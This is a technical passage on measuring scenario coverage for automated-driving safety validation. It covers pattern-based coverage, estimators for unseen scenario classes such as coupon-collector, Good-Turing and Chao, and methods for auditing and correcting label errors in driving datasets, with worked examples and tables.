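Two recent methods check recordings against lists of traffic patterns instead of parameter bins. Mühlenstädt and Bause, whose graphs of road users were described earlier, drew 18 patterns by hand, including a cut-in and a cut-out at an intersection, and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2 and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Cut-outs at intersections appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but 0.3% of the simulated ones, while simple following was more common in the simulation (42.3% against 31.8%). Even when a pattern appeared in both data sets, the simulation sometimes lacked common speeds, such as 12 to 15 m/s for a vehicle in the neighbouring lane.

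A team can act on this comparison by adding the missing cut-outs to its simulation. Mühlenstädt and Bause also report an overall "node coverage" of 62%, which appears to be the share of road users that belong to at least one pattern, much like actor-based coverage. Their patterns describe single moments, so they do not show whether a lane change takes two seconds or eight.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of 68 conflict types, taken from a large American study of everyday driving. Its model predicts which of these types occur in each scene of 5 to 15 seconds. The model learned from labels that a vision-language model had given to 80,000 scenes from the test fleet of the company Nuro. SCOUT uses data that the vehicle's own software has already computed, so it does not process the camera images again. This cuts the time per scene from 69.4 to 7.3 seconds,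 and the time for the full set of 90,000 scenes on one processor from about 72 days to 8. The average F1 score fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. But the reference labels came from a mostly automated process, so the scores partly measure how well automated systems agree with each other.

Yildiz and colleagues give no coverage percentage for SCOUT (Scenario Coverage Oversight and Understanding Tool). They report how accurately it labels conflicts, but not which of the 68 types were missing from the fleet's driving. The graph method comes slightly closer to measuring coverage because it compares two data sets, but it would not detect a situation missing from both.

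### Gaps that no coverage figure can reveal

A situation missing from both the tag list and the recordings lowers none of these figures. Suppose someone adds the tag "vehicle driving the wrong way" to the 18 tags in the highD experiment, and none of the recorded vehicles did this. There are now 190 pairs of tag and class, ten of them empty, so tag-based coverage for n = 1 drops from 100% to 94.7%. The database already lacked wrong-way drivers, but the metric only includes that gap once the tag is on the list.

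Recordings can also reveal a gap in the list. If a wrong-way driver did pass the camera and fitted no class, actor-based coverage would fall and a reviewer could find out why. The gap stays hidden if the event fits an existing class. The transporter with the backward-facing car, for example, would count as fully covered under "following".

All of these metrics also take the ODD as given. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a vehicle must deal safely with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those it was designed for, and they leave measuring the difference to future research. Statistical methods can estimate how many classes a team has yet to see, but only for driving similar to what it has recorded.

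## Estimating which scenario classes are missing

Statistical methods can put a limit on how common a missing class is likely to be, or estimate how many classes are missing, but they cannot identify them. The coupon-collector method calculates how much driving a team needs to record before it has probably seen every class. Estimators from ecology use the number of classes seen only once or twice to estimate how many have not been seen at all.

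### Seeing every class at least once

In the coupon collector's problem, someone draws coupons at random until they have one of every type. For M equally common types, this takes M × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) draws on average, so a person rolling a die needs about 14.7 rolls on average to see all six faces. If some types are rare, it takes much longer, and the rarest type usually comes last.

Hauer and colleagues treat each recorded scenario as a draw and each scenario class as a type of coupon. Their method has five steps:

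1. Assign the recorded scenarios to classes and calculate each class's share of the total.
2. Add a hypothetical class that nobody has seen, with a chosen share p.
3. Multiply the known shares by 1 − p, so that all the shares add up to 1 again.
4. Have a computer draw scenarios at random until it has drawn every class, including the hypothetical one, and note the number of draws. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
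5. Find the number S such that a proportion τ of the runs, for example 95%, finished within S draws.

Hauer and colleagues consider the team's list complete for that p and τ if the team has more than S recorded scenarios and has not found a new class. In one of their examples, a team has 50,000 motorway scenarios in 45 classes. For p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.99, S is 46,561, so the team can stop recording. For p = 0.00001, S is 512,982, so the team has to continue.

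A short formula gives nearly the same numbers when the hypothetical class is much rarer than the known ones. It is the calculation from the first section for miles without a fatal failure, with scenarios in place of miles:

S = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.95, S is about 29,960. For small p, S is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, so a class ten times rarer needs ten times as many scenarios. The table compares the formula with two of the simulated catalogues at 95%.

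| Share p of the unseen class | Formula | Simulation, 15 motorway classes | Simulation, 30 city classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,994 | 2,991 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,966 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 332,544 | 299,600 |

In the first two rows, the city figures are much higher because half of the known city classes have shares of only 0.0001 to 0.0005, and the simulation has to draw all those too. A team that already has examples of its known classes does not need to find them again, so the formula is more useful to it than the simulation. The motorway figure in the last row is 11% above the formula's, too large a difference to be chance. The formula gives about the same figure for p = 0.000009, so rounding in the simulation may be the cause.

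If an hour of motorway driving yields 100 scenarios (an invented figure), recording 29,956 scenarios takes about 300 hours. A wrong-way driver who appears once in 100,000 hours accounts for one in 10 million scenarios, and a 95% chance of recording one takes 300,000 hours. For a class as rare as a fatal crash, the coupon-collector method requires 275 million miles of driving, the same distance needed to prove safety directly.

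### What passing the test means

A claim of completeness means little unless it states p, because every data set is complete for some value of p. For example, a team with only 1,000 scenarios passes at 95% for p = 0.003. A team can therefore always pass if it chooses p after counting its recordings.

Hauer and colleagues interpret their 99% as the probability that no new class with a share of p or more exists. The calculation shows only that if one such class existed, the recordings would have contained it with 99% probability. The difference matters when there are many rare classes. Suppose real traffic includes 100 classes with a share of 0.0001 each, and a team records 29,956 scenarios, which is enough to pass at 95%. Each class still has a 5% chance of not appearing, so the team misses five of them on average.

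A stricter test is to fix the catalogue first and then record new scenarios. If the missing classes have a combined share M of traffic, the probability that S new scenarios include none of them is (1 − M)^S. So if 29,956 new scenarios all fit the catalogue, the team can say with 95% confidence that the missing classes have a combined share below 0.0001. The catalogue with five missing classes would almost certainly fail this test, because their combined share is 0.0005.

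### Why finer classes need more data

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to classes that software formed by clustering. They cut the highD drone recordings into three-second scenarios, each with the positions and speeds of one target vehicle and up to eight vehicles around it. A neural network called the encoder compresses each scenario into 64 numbers. The software replaces these with the closest entry in a *codebook*, a table of such sets of numbers, and a second network tries to reconstruct the scenario from that entry alone.

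Training adjusts both networks and the codebook to make the reconstruction more accurate. It also favours entries that predict whether the target vehicle will next keep its lane, move left or move right. After training, each entry represents a group of similar scenarios, which serves as a class. An earlier version of the method used only 49 of its 60 entries. Roßberg and colleagues shift rarely used entries towards the data during training, and their three codebooks used 64 of 64 entries, 128 of 128 and 253 of 256.

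They then calculated the required number of scenarios at 95% confidence:

| Classes in use | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data contained 9,841 scenarios, which is enough only for 64 classes at p = 0.001. At the same p, 128 classes require three times as many scenarios as the data contained, and 253 classes 3.6 times as many. Roßberg and colleagues write at one point that increasing p increases the required number, but in their table the number falls as p increases, consistent with the formula.

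A catalogue with more classes needs more data because the same scenarios are divided among more classes. A class with a single example among 9,841 has a share of about 0.0001, and it takes about 3 × 9,841 ≈ 29,500 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing it again. This is close to the 29,986 in the table, so the catalogue with 128 classes probably contains one class with a single example. Any catalogue with such a class needs about three times its current data, whatever its size. To pass this version of the test at 95%, a team needs at least three examples of its rarest class, and more if several classes are equally rare.

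S depends on the rarest class, so Roßberg and colleagues' result is compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of classes hardly affected S, although Roßberg and colleagues think the two contradict each other. At p = 0.00001, the hypothetical class is much rarer than any known class, and all three catalogues need about 300,000 scenarios. The jump in required scenarios from 64 to 128 classes at p = 0.001 is clear, but the increase from 128 to 253 is uncertain because the published standard deviations are 17% to 27% of the required numbers.

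With finer classes, the scenarios within each class were more alike, as the reconstruction error on test data fell from 4.40 with 64 classes to 2.70 with 253. But predictions of the target vehicle's next manoeuvre did not improve, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure of how many classes are best.

The shares in this experiment also differ from road frequencies, because Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenarios before lane keeping, moves to the left and moves to the right. On the road, drivers keep their lane most of the time. Suppose that 1% of three-second scenarios on the road come just before a move to the left. In the balanced data they make up a third, so a class of such scenarios with a share of 0.001 in that data has a share of only about 0.00003 on the road. A 95% chance of recording the class at least once in ordinary driving then takes about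 100,000 scenarios, rather than the 3,000 calculated from the balanced share. A team that knows how common each manoeuvre is on the road can correct the shares before running the simulation.

### Counting the classes seen once

Ecologists who trap animals and linguists who count words also need to estimate what they have not yet seen. Their most useful clue is the number of species or words that have appeared only once. If a team has n scenarios and f₁ classes with exactly one example, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the share of traffic that belongs to unseen classes is

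f₁ / n.

This is also the estimated probability that the next scenario will belong to a new class. Any of the n scenarios could have been recorded last, and f₁ of them are the only examples of their classes, so each of those would have introduced a new class had it come last.

To estimate the number of missing classes, the team also needs f₂, the number of classes with exactly two examples. *Chao's lower bound* on the number of missing classes is f₁² / (2f₂).

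In the earlier example with 100 rare classes, a team that records 29,956 scenarios should find about 15 of them once and 22 twice. The Good-Turing estimate is 15 / 29,956 ≈ 0.0005, and Chao's bound is 15² / (2 × 22) ≈ 5. Both are correct, since the team has missed five classes with a share of 0.0001 each. Chao's bound is accurate here because the rare classes are equally rare. If some are much rarer than others, the true number of missed classes can be far above the bound.

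Another estimator, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new classes further recording will find. For a second sample as large as the first, the prediction is the number of classes seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with the butterflies trapped by the naturalist Corbet, who had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. The estimator predicts 75 new species from another two years of trapping. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that. A team with 1,000 hours of recordings can therefore use it to predict how many new classes the next 1,000 hours will contain, but a prediction for the next 10,000 hours may be unreliable.

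A *saturation curve* graphs the same information by plotting the number of classes found against the number of scenarios recorded. It rises steeply at first and flattens as new classes become rare. Its slope at the end is roughly f₁ / n, which in the example is one new class per 2,000 scenarios. Cui and colleagues use this flattening in a rule for deciding when to stop testing in a simulator. Testing can stop when the latest runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, every required condition has been tested, and few runs contain simulator errors.

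A curve can also flatten because the recordings have become repetitive. If a team records the same motorway every day in summer, the curve will level off by August and may rise again when the first snow falls.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for a better estimator than Good-Turing for each sample. The estimators it found had a mean squared error about 80% of Good-Turing's. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations with fewer examples than a system needs to handle them reliably. This is useful for scenario databases, because one recorded cut-in proves that the class exists but gives almost no information about its range of gaps and speeds. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) notes that no single estimator performs well in all settings.

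### A test on real driving data

In *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a thesis written with the StreetWise project, Celin (2019) tried such estimators on data where the number of possible classes was known. The data came from twenty drivers on a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort in the Netherlands, by day and in dry weather. Celin divided the road within 15 m of the ego vehicle into twelve cells, with two ahead and two behind in each of three lanes. Each combination of occupied cells is a class, which gives 2,510 classes for at most six vehicles. Each class describes a snapshot, so the cut-in at 12 m appears as a change from one class to another. A cut-in at 20 m does not appear, because it happens outside the cells.

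Celin used two estimators by Chao and Lee and one by Chao and Yang. The first two have the form

estimated number of classes = (F + f₁γ²) / (1 − f₁/n),

where F is the number of classes seen and γ measures how unequal the class frequencies are. They differ only in how they estimate γ. The estimator by Chao and Yang applies the same idea only to classes with few examples, up to a limit that the analyst chooses.

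| | Up to three vehicles | Up to six vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Possible classes | 299 | 2,510 |
| Classes seen | 294 | 616 |
| Classes seen once | 5 | 163 |
| Classes seen twice | 12 | 77 |
| Chao and Lee, first estimate | 306 | 1,812 |
| Chao and Lee, second estimate | 307 | 4,494 |
| Chao and Yang | 295 | 1,182 |

With up to three vehicles, all the estimates were close to the true number, but the drivers had already met almost every class. With up to six, the estimates ranged from 1,182 to 4,494, implying that the data were 14% to 52% complete. The two Chao and Lee estimates differ because γ was 2.70 in one and 4.86 in the other. Celin set the limit for the Chao and Yang estimator at 150 examples instead of the 10 used for three vehicles, and a lower limit would have made that estimate even lower. The estimators were therefore least reliable when many classes were missing, which is when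 a team most needs them.

This was partly foreseeable from the counts of rarely seen classes. For up to three vehicles, the numbers of classes seen once, twice and three times fell towards zero as the data grew. For up to six, they were still rising at the end, so Celin concluded that the team should keep collecting data.

The whole data set had 23,412 scenes, so the Good-Turing estimate for the unseen classes is 163 / 23,412, or 0.7% of scenes. The drivers had met only a quarter of the possible classes, but those classes account for about 99% of scenes on that route, so a developer could truthfully call the data either 25% or 99% complete. Some of the 2,510 arrangements may never occur in traffic. The drivers met only four of the 924 arrangements that put six vehicles within 15 m of the ego vehicle.

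### When the assumptions fail

All of these methods assume that scenarios are independent draws, but scenarios from the same drive share weather, road and traffic. Suppose a class occurs only in fog, 1% of drives are foggy, and the class makes up 1% of the scenarios on a foggy drive, so its overall share is 0.0001. A team that records 100 drives with 300 scenarios each has the required 30,000 scenarios, but its chance of missing the class is 38%, rather than the 5% it would be if the draws were independent, mainly because there is a 37% chance that none of the drives is foggy. Celin's data have the same weakness, because each driver contributed an average of almost 1,200 scenes from a route that takes about 50 minutes.

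The team also has to record in the right places. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. The team can partly address this by applying the test separately to each part of the ODD. Four kinds of weather, each by day and by night, give eight combinations, so a limit of p = 0.0001 in each takes about 240,000 scenarios instead of 30,000. This still covers only the conditions the team has thought of.

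Traffic also changes, so a class absent from last year's recordings may be common next year. Betschinske and colleagues note that older data may therefore be less relevant to a new system.

Finally, the labeller has to recognise a new class when one appears. Hauer and colleagues based one of their examples on American recordings that researchers had sorted into six predefined classes, so no seventh could appear. The codebook assigns every scenario to the closest entry, even if it is not very close. Celin's software placed cars from a fourth lane in the nearest of its three lanes. Each of these rules hides new classes and makes the data look more complete. Tracking errors can make the data look less complete by creating false classes with one example each. If 50 of Celin's 163 single-example classes were false, Chao's bound would fall from 173 missing classes to 83.

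### Rare classes and the choice of p

Hauer and colleagues leave the choice of p open. Severity is a sensible basis for it, because a rare class that often kills people can matter more than a common one that never does. Betschinske and colleagues describe a suitable calculation from ISO 21448 for hazardous behaviour. It divides the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm.

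The same calculation works for a missing class. Suppose a developer accepts one death per billion kilometres from such a class. If one encounter in 100 is fatal, the vehicle can meet the class at most once per 10 million km, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million km of driving without meeting it. If only one encounter in 100,000 is fatal, 30,000 km is enough. But nobody knows how severe an unseen class is, so a cautious developer has to assume a high severity, and the required distance soon becomes impractical.

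A limit for each class also leaves the total uncertain if there are many classes. The safety researcher Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two vehicles that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise every million miles on average. The first can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once per 100 million miles. The testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles. The testers see only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

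Testers could tell which of the two situations they are in by counting the kinds of surprise that occur only once. The first vehicle would have almost none, and the second about 990. Estimating how many kinds remain unseen is harder. With 990 kinds seen once and five seen twice, Chao's bound gives about 98,000 missing kinds. If chance had produced three kinds seen twice, the bound would be about 163,000, and with eight it would be about 61,000.

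If real traffic has a heavy tail, meaning a large number of very rare events, a developer cannot make the vehicle safe by adding each surprise to the catalogue as it occurs. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could then be economically infeasible, even if the vehicle handles every known one. How closely real traffic fits this description is uncertain, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide.

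In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that developers need to find only enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He doubts that training alone will achieve this in the foreseeable future and expects robotaxis to keep relying on remote human assistants in unfamiliar situations, which requires the vehicle to recognise when it needs help.

An unseen class is also not necessarily dangerous. A vehicle that brakes for any large object in its lane can handle a fallen ladder or a loose horse without having a class for either. This general skill helps less when familiar objects have an unfamiliar meaning. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the vehicle should stop and then go when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the vehicle has to wait until the worker turns it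 to "slow".

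## Measuring label errors and correcting the results for them

The coverage figures and missing-class estimates in the last two sections depend on the accuracy of their labels. A team can rarely get every label right, but it can measure how often its labeller is wrong and sometimes correct its results for those errors. The correction works well for common classes but fails for very rare ones.

### Where label errors come from

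Most research on labelling mistakes concerns perception data, in which annotators mark cars, pedestrians and signs in images and laser scans. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) is based on 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. Two researchers independently coded about 1,050 passages from more than 50 hours of conversation, agreed with a kappa of 0.8, and identified 64 kinds of problem. The team dropped those that came up three times or fewer and merged the rest into 18 error types in three groups.

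The right-hand column of the table applies each type to scenario labels, which the study did not cover.

| Error type | Possible form in cut-in labels |
|---|---|
| **Completeness** | |
| Missing attributes | The label lacks the tag "rain" |
| No feedback loop | Nobody tells the annotators that they start every label too late |
| Privacy omissions | The team leaves out recordings because it is unsure whether it may keep them |
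| Omitted edge cases | The guide has no rule for a motorcycle riding between lanes |
| Selection bias | Nearly all the recorded cut-ins happened in daylight |
| Unsynchronised sensors | Radar and camera place the car in different lanes at the same moment |
| **Accuracy** | |
| Wrong class | "Following" instead of "cut-in" |
| Bounding-box errors | The car's position is 30 cm off, so it seems to cross the line too early |
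| Wrong level of detail | The guide has one class for all lane changes, the catalogue several |
| Insufficient guidance | No rule fixes when a cut-in begins |
| Bias-driven errors | Annotators confirm whatever the software suggests |
| **Consistency** | |
| Disagreement between annotators | Only one of two annotators counts a brief crossing |
| Ambiguous instructions | "Close ahead" means 20 m to one person and 50 m to another |
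| Not knowing the purpose | Annotators skip distant cut-ins that the exposure estimate needs |
| Misaligned hand-offs | A supplier works from last year's definition |
| Limited review and logging | Nobody can find out who changed a label |
| No shared standards | Two suppliers' counts are not comparable |
| Mismatch between sensor types | Labels from video and from radar start half a second apart |

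Nearly all of the 18 error types also apply to scenario labels, because most of them concern people, instructions and organisation. Bounding-box errors affect scenario labels only indirectly, through the tracks that the software builds from the boxes. Scenario labels also have a start and an end, and none of the 18 types separately covers errors in these.

The interviewees most often mentioned missing feedback, selection bias, insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions, but the number of mentions does not show which type of error spoils the most labels. Several types in the taxonomy are also causes of errors rather than errors. The taxonomy is therefore most useful as a checklist. The four practitioners who reviewed it for Saeeda and colleagues saw it much the same way, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use.

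Tight budgets make several of these problems worse. *RE for AI in Practice*, a companion paper by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), reports that cost-cutting had in some cases halved the share of labels reviewed by hand, and that misclassifications followed in the unchecked data. One interviewee said that fixing such errors costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place.

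### Auditing a sample

To measure its error rates, a team needs an audit in which reviewers relabel a sample of the recordings. Reviewers measure precision by checking events that the labeller found, but to measure recall they have to search stretches of driving where it found nothing.

*CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos from cities around the world, shows how much precision and recall can differ. A reviewer checked an object detector's output on 480 frames, accepted all 1,296 boxes and found 423 objects that the detector had missed. Precision was therefore 100%, but recall was only 75% overall, 58% for motorcycles and 31% for traffic lights. The reviewer would not have found these errors by checking only the boxes.

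Even the 100% may be too high, because the reviewer could see the detector's boxes, and *CROWD* warns that this can make people accept them too readily. In a blind audit, such as Wang and Zhou's audit of driver takeovers, reviewers label each clip without seeing its original label. To measure precision this way, a team can mix clips labelled as cut-ins with similar clips that have no cut-in label, so that reviewers cannot guess a clip's label from the fact that it was selected.

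The sample size limits what an audit can show. If 300 random checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, by the same calculation as for miles driven without a fatal failure. But the sample may not include a single rare scenario. The table assumes 100,000 segments of driving, 20 of which contain a particular rare event.

| Segments checked, all labels correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance that the sample has none of the 20 events |
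|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 54% |

An error rate of 1% allows 1,000 wrong labels among the 100,000 segments. Only 20 segments are rare events, so the labeller could get all of them wrong and still pass.

The usual remedy is to sample each class separately, for example 300 labels per class, and to check every label in classes that have fewer. Even then, the error rates for very small classes remain uncertain. In *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video*, Bao, Zhao and Li (2026) combine seven public data sets into 86,624 labelled segments. A car drives straight ahead in its lane in 45,060 of them, while only ten show a "right nudge", a small move to the right within the lane to avoid an obstacle. When testing recognition models on classes with fewer than 20 test examples, they report exact (Clopper–Pearson)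 confidence intervals instead of a single score. The same method suits label audits. If reviewers check ten labels and find all of them correct, the labeller's error rate on new recordings could still be as high as 31%.

The team also has to spread the sample over vehicles, roads and weather, because label errors tend to cluster. A faulty camera can spoil every label from one car, so the team learns much less from 300 checks on ten drives than from 300 checks on 300 drives. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026), which develops checks for a railway data set, warns that a badly chosen sample can seriously misjudge label quality.

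Finally, the team has to decide what counts as an error. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used driving data set. The images had 896 original labels. Under strict rules, the researchers found 206 pedestrians whose labels were missing or badly placed. The count rose to 862 when they included very small figures, uncertain cases and areas that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which also examines KITTI, concludes that there is no definitive way to define a label error.

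Bao and colleagues found that their sources for scenario labels could differ by several seconds on when an action began or ended. For lane changes taken from maps, they therefore keep only the interval from 1.5 seconds before the vehicle crosses the line to one second after. An audit could use a similar tolerance and count a cut-in as found if the label includes the moment of crossing. It should then report timing errors separately, since a label that starts late can miss the part of the cut-in that matters for braking.

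### What a large audit found

The largest audit of this kind is in *DriveDNA*, the study of driving habits from the section on border cases. Its software uses rules to find six kinds of event in recordings of people driving their own cars. Five annotators then watched front-camera clips of about 1,000 events of each of five kinds. For the sixth kind, lane changes by the recorded car, they watched every candidate with usable video.

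| Event | Found by the rules | Checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 36,004 | 999 | 99.6% |
| Acceleration | 44,537 | 999 | 98.6% |
| Following a car | 127,991 | 1,000 | 96.8% |
| Driving through a curve | 10,688 | 1,000 | 95.9% |
| Turn at an intersection | 34,706 | 1,000 | 94.8% |
| Lane change | 37,287 | 36,488 | 61.2% |

The annotators confirmed 22,322 of the 36,488 lane-change candidates and rejected 14,152. A single random sample from all six classes would have hidden this high error rate, because lane changes make up only an eighth of all events and the overall precision, weighted by the number of events, is about 93%.

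The errors also depended on the type of car. On several Ford models, the lane-line tracking falsely showed the car drifting sideways, and precision for lane changes was far below average. A team that used the raw candidates to compare vehicles would conclude that Ford drivers change lanes unusually often.

*DriveDNA* reports no recall, because the annotators watched only events that the rules had found. The lane-change rules are deliberately loose, so they may miss few lane changes, but nobody searched the remaining video. The rules also require a speed of at least 15 mph, which excludes lane changes in slow queues. The 22,322 confirmed events are still a good source of examples, but dividing their number by the hours driven gives only a lower limit on how often drivers change lanes.

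Cut-ins by other cars would probably be harder to audit from the same clips. A front camera does not show a car in the blind spot beside the ego vehicle, so a reviewer watching its video cannot find the cut-ins the camera missed. Measuring recall for those requires an independent view, such as from side cameras or a drone.

### Finding errors automatically

Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers have built software that searches for suspicious ones. The simplest kind applies physical rules. Bao and colleagues compare each label with how far the car's heading changed, since the heading changes a lot in a turn but only a little in a lane change. They removed 1,747 segments this way. Such checks catch impossible labels, but they miss plausible labels on the wrong event and may delete real but unusual manoeuvres.

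Other methods use a model trained on the labels themselves. If errors are few and scattered, the model still learns the general pattern, and a label that contradicts its prediction produces a high loss, the measure of error used in training. Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, ranked labels and predictions by this loss and checked the 200 most suspicious cases in each data set. Of these, 47.5% were real errors in KITTI and 15.5% in BDD100K, another driving data set. They could not calculate recall because nobody knew how many errors there were in total.

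The mathematical argument for the method assumes that wrong labels occur at random. Systematic errors violate this assumption. If annotators label every motorcycle that cuts in as "following", the model learns to do the same, and the loss stays low.

Tests with artificial errors can also make a method look better than it is. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted, swapped and invented labels and trained a network to find the changes. The table shows the network's results on Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes.

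| | Artificial errors | Known real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the data | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Alarms that were right | 40.2% | 6.6% |

With real errors, a reviewer would have to check about 15 alarms for each error found. The 70.4% probably overestimates recall, because the list of 459 errors came entirely from the alarms of this method and an older one, and so leaves out any errors that both missed.

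The recheck of KITTI avoided this problem because people searched the images for every pedestrian. In one comparison, it had found 330 missing or badly placed labels. Two object detectors picked up 186 and 260 of them, missing 44% and 21%. When the researchers also counted smaller figures, up to 66% went unnoticed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues also tested ways to correct the errors. In the cheapest method, eleven people answered one question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian, and this introduced more errors than it removed. Getting more reliable answers required two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and extra annotators for disputed boxes.

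All these results concern objects in images. For scenario labels, a team could run two different labelling methods and have a reviewer check the cases where they disagree. This finds errors that only one method makes, but two methods that use the same tracks will probably both miss a car that comes out of a blind spot. A vision-language model could provide a more independent check, although *DriveDNA* reports poor results for a small one. Given four still images from each confirmed event, Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right one of six classes 35% of the time and recognised 1% of the lane changes. Larger models that process the whole video may do much better, but a team would have to measure their precision and recall as well.

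### Correcting a count

Once a team knows its labeller's error rates, it can try to calculate the true number of events from the number of labels. The calculations in the rest of this section illustrate this with invented figures.

Take the 100,000 segments with 20 rare events again. The labeller has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means that it wrongly labels one in 1,000 segments that do not contain the event. It then produces

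0.8 × 20 + 0.001 × 99,980 ≈ 16 + 100 = 116 labels.

Only 16 of the 116 are right, a precision of 14%, and the measured exposure is almost six times the true one.

To reverse the calculation, let π be the true share of segments with the event, r the recall, f the false-positive rate and q the share of segments that receive the label. Labels come from events that the labeller finds and from false alarms on the rest, so

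q = rπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

In this example, the formula gives (0.00116 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0002, or 20 events in 100,000 segments. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The answer is right only because the example uses the exact false-positive rate. The table shows how the answer changes for classes of different sizes if the team believes the rate is 0.05% or 0.15% instead.

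| True events | Labels | Corrected with 0.05% | Corrected with 0.1% | Corrected with 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 116 | 83 | 20 | −43 |
| 500 | 500 | 562 | 500 | 438 |
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 5,059 | 5,000 | 4,941 |

The mistake changes the result by about 1% for 5,000 events, but for 20 events the corrected count is either four times too high or negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate becomes negative whenever the share of positive results is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. Replacing the −43 with zero would suggest that the event never happens.

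In the middle row, the labeller misses 100 of the 500 events and adds about 100 false ones, so the raw count is correct although a fifth of the labels are wrong. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the individual labels are right.

Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough is impractical for the rare class. To know a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers have to check about 15,000 segments without the event, and the range for the corrected count is still −43 to 83. Narrowing it to within five events would take about 2.4 million segments, 24 times as many as the team has. Even knowing the rate exactly would not be enough, because the number of false alarms varies by chance. If the average is 100, the number often lies between 80 and 120, which moves the corrected count by up to about 25 in either direction.

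Medical statisticians have faced a milder form of the same problem. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) used simulations to test the formula for estimating how many people had had COVID-19. The false-positive rate generally affected the bias more than recall did. When 1% of people had been infected and the false-positive rate was also 1%, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 90% of the time. The rare event in the example is 50 times less common than infection was in that simulation.

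The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% on straight roads and 0.5% on bends, and 5% of the audited segments were bends. The audit would then measure an average rate of 0.12%. If 20% of the team's next 100,000 segments are bends, the actual rate is 0.18%, and the formula estimates 95 events when there are really 20. The team would think the event had become almost five times as common, although only the route had changed.

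A team that corrects a count should therefore report a range that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, does this with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of papers at random 10,000 times, varies the two error rates within their uncertainty each time, and applies the formula to each set. A driving team could draw whole drives instead of papers to account for the tendency of errors to occur together within a drive.

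Correction doesn't help when the labeller finds nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true number is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that looked for mistakes in customer transactions handled by AI agents. In one batch, the judge flagged no mistakes, but people confirmed 23. A count of zero from a labeller with low recall is therefore weak evidence that a scenario class is absent.

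### What people have to review

For a rare class, reviewing every label takes less work than correcting the count and is more reliable. Reviewers can check 116 clips in an hour or two, remove the 100 false ones and keep 16 confirmed events. Dividing 16 by the recall of 80% then gives an estimate of 20 events, without needing the false-positive rate. The review also removes the false labels from the database, while the formula corrects only the total. Without a review, an engineer who drew test cases from the 116 labels would mostly get scenarios that do not contain the event.

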